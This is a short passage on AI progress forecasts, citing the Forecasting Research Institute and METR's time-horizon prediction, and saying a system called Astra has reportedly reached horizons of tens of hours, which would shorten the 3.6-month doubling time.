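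The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its original paper, METR considered it likely that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once the horizon reached tens of hours, and that the next milestone would then come sooner. Astra has reportedly reached that range, so if the prediction is right, the doubling time should soon fall clearly below 3.6 months.
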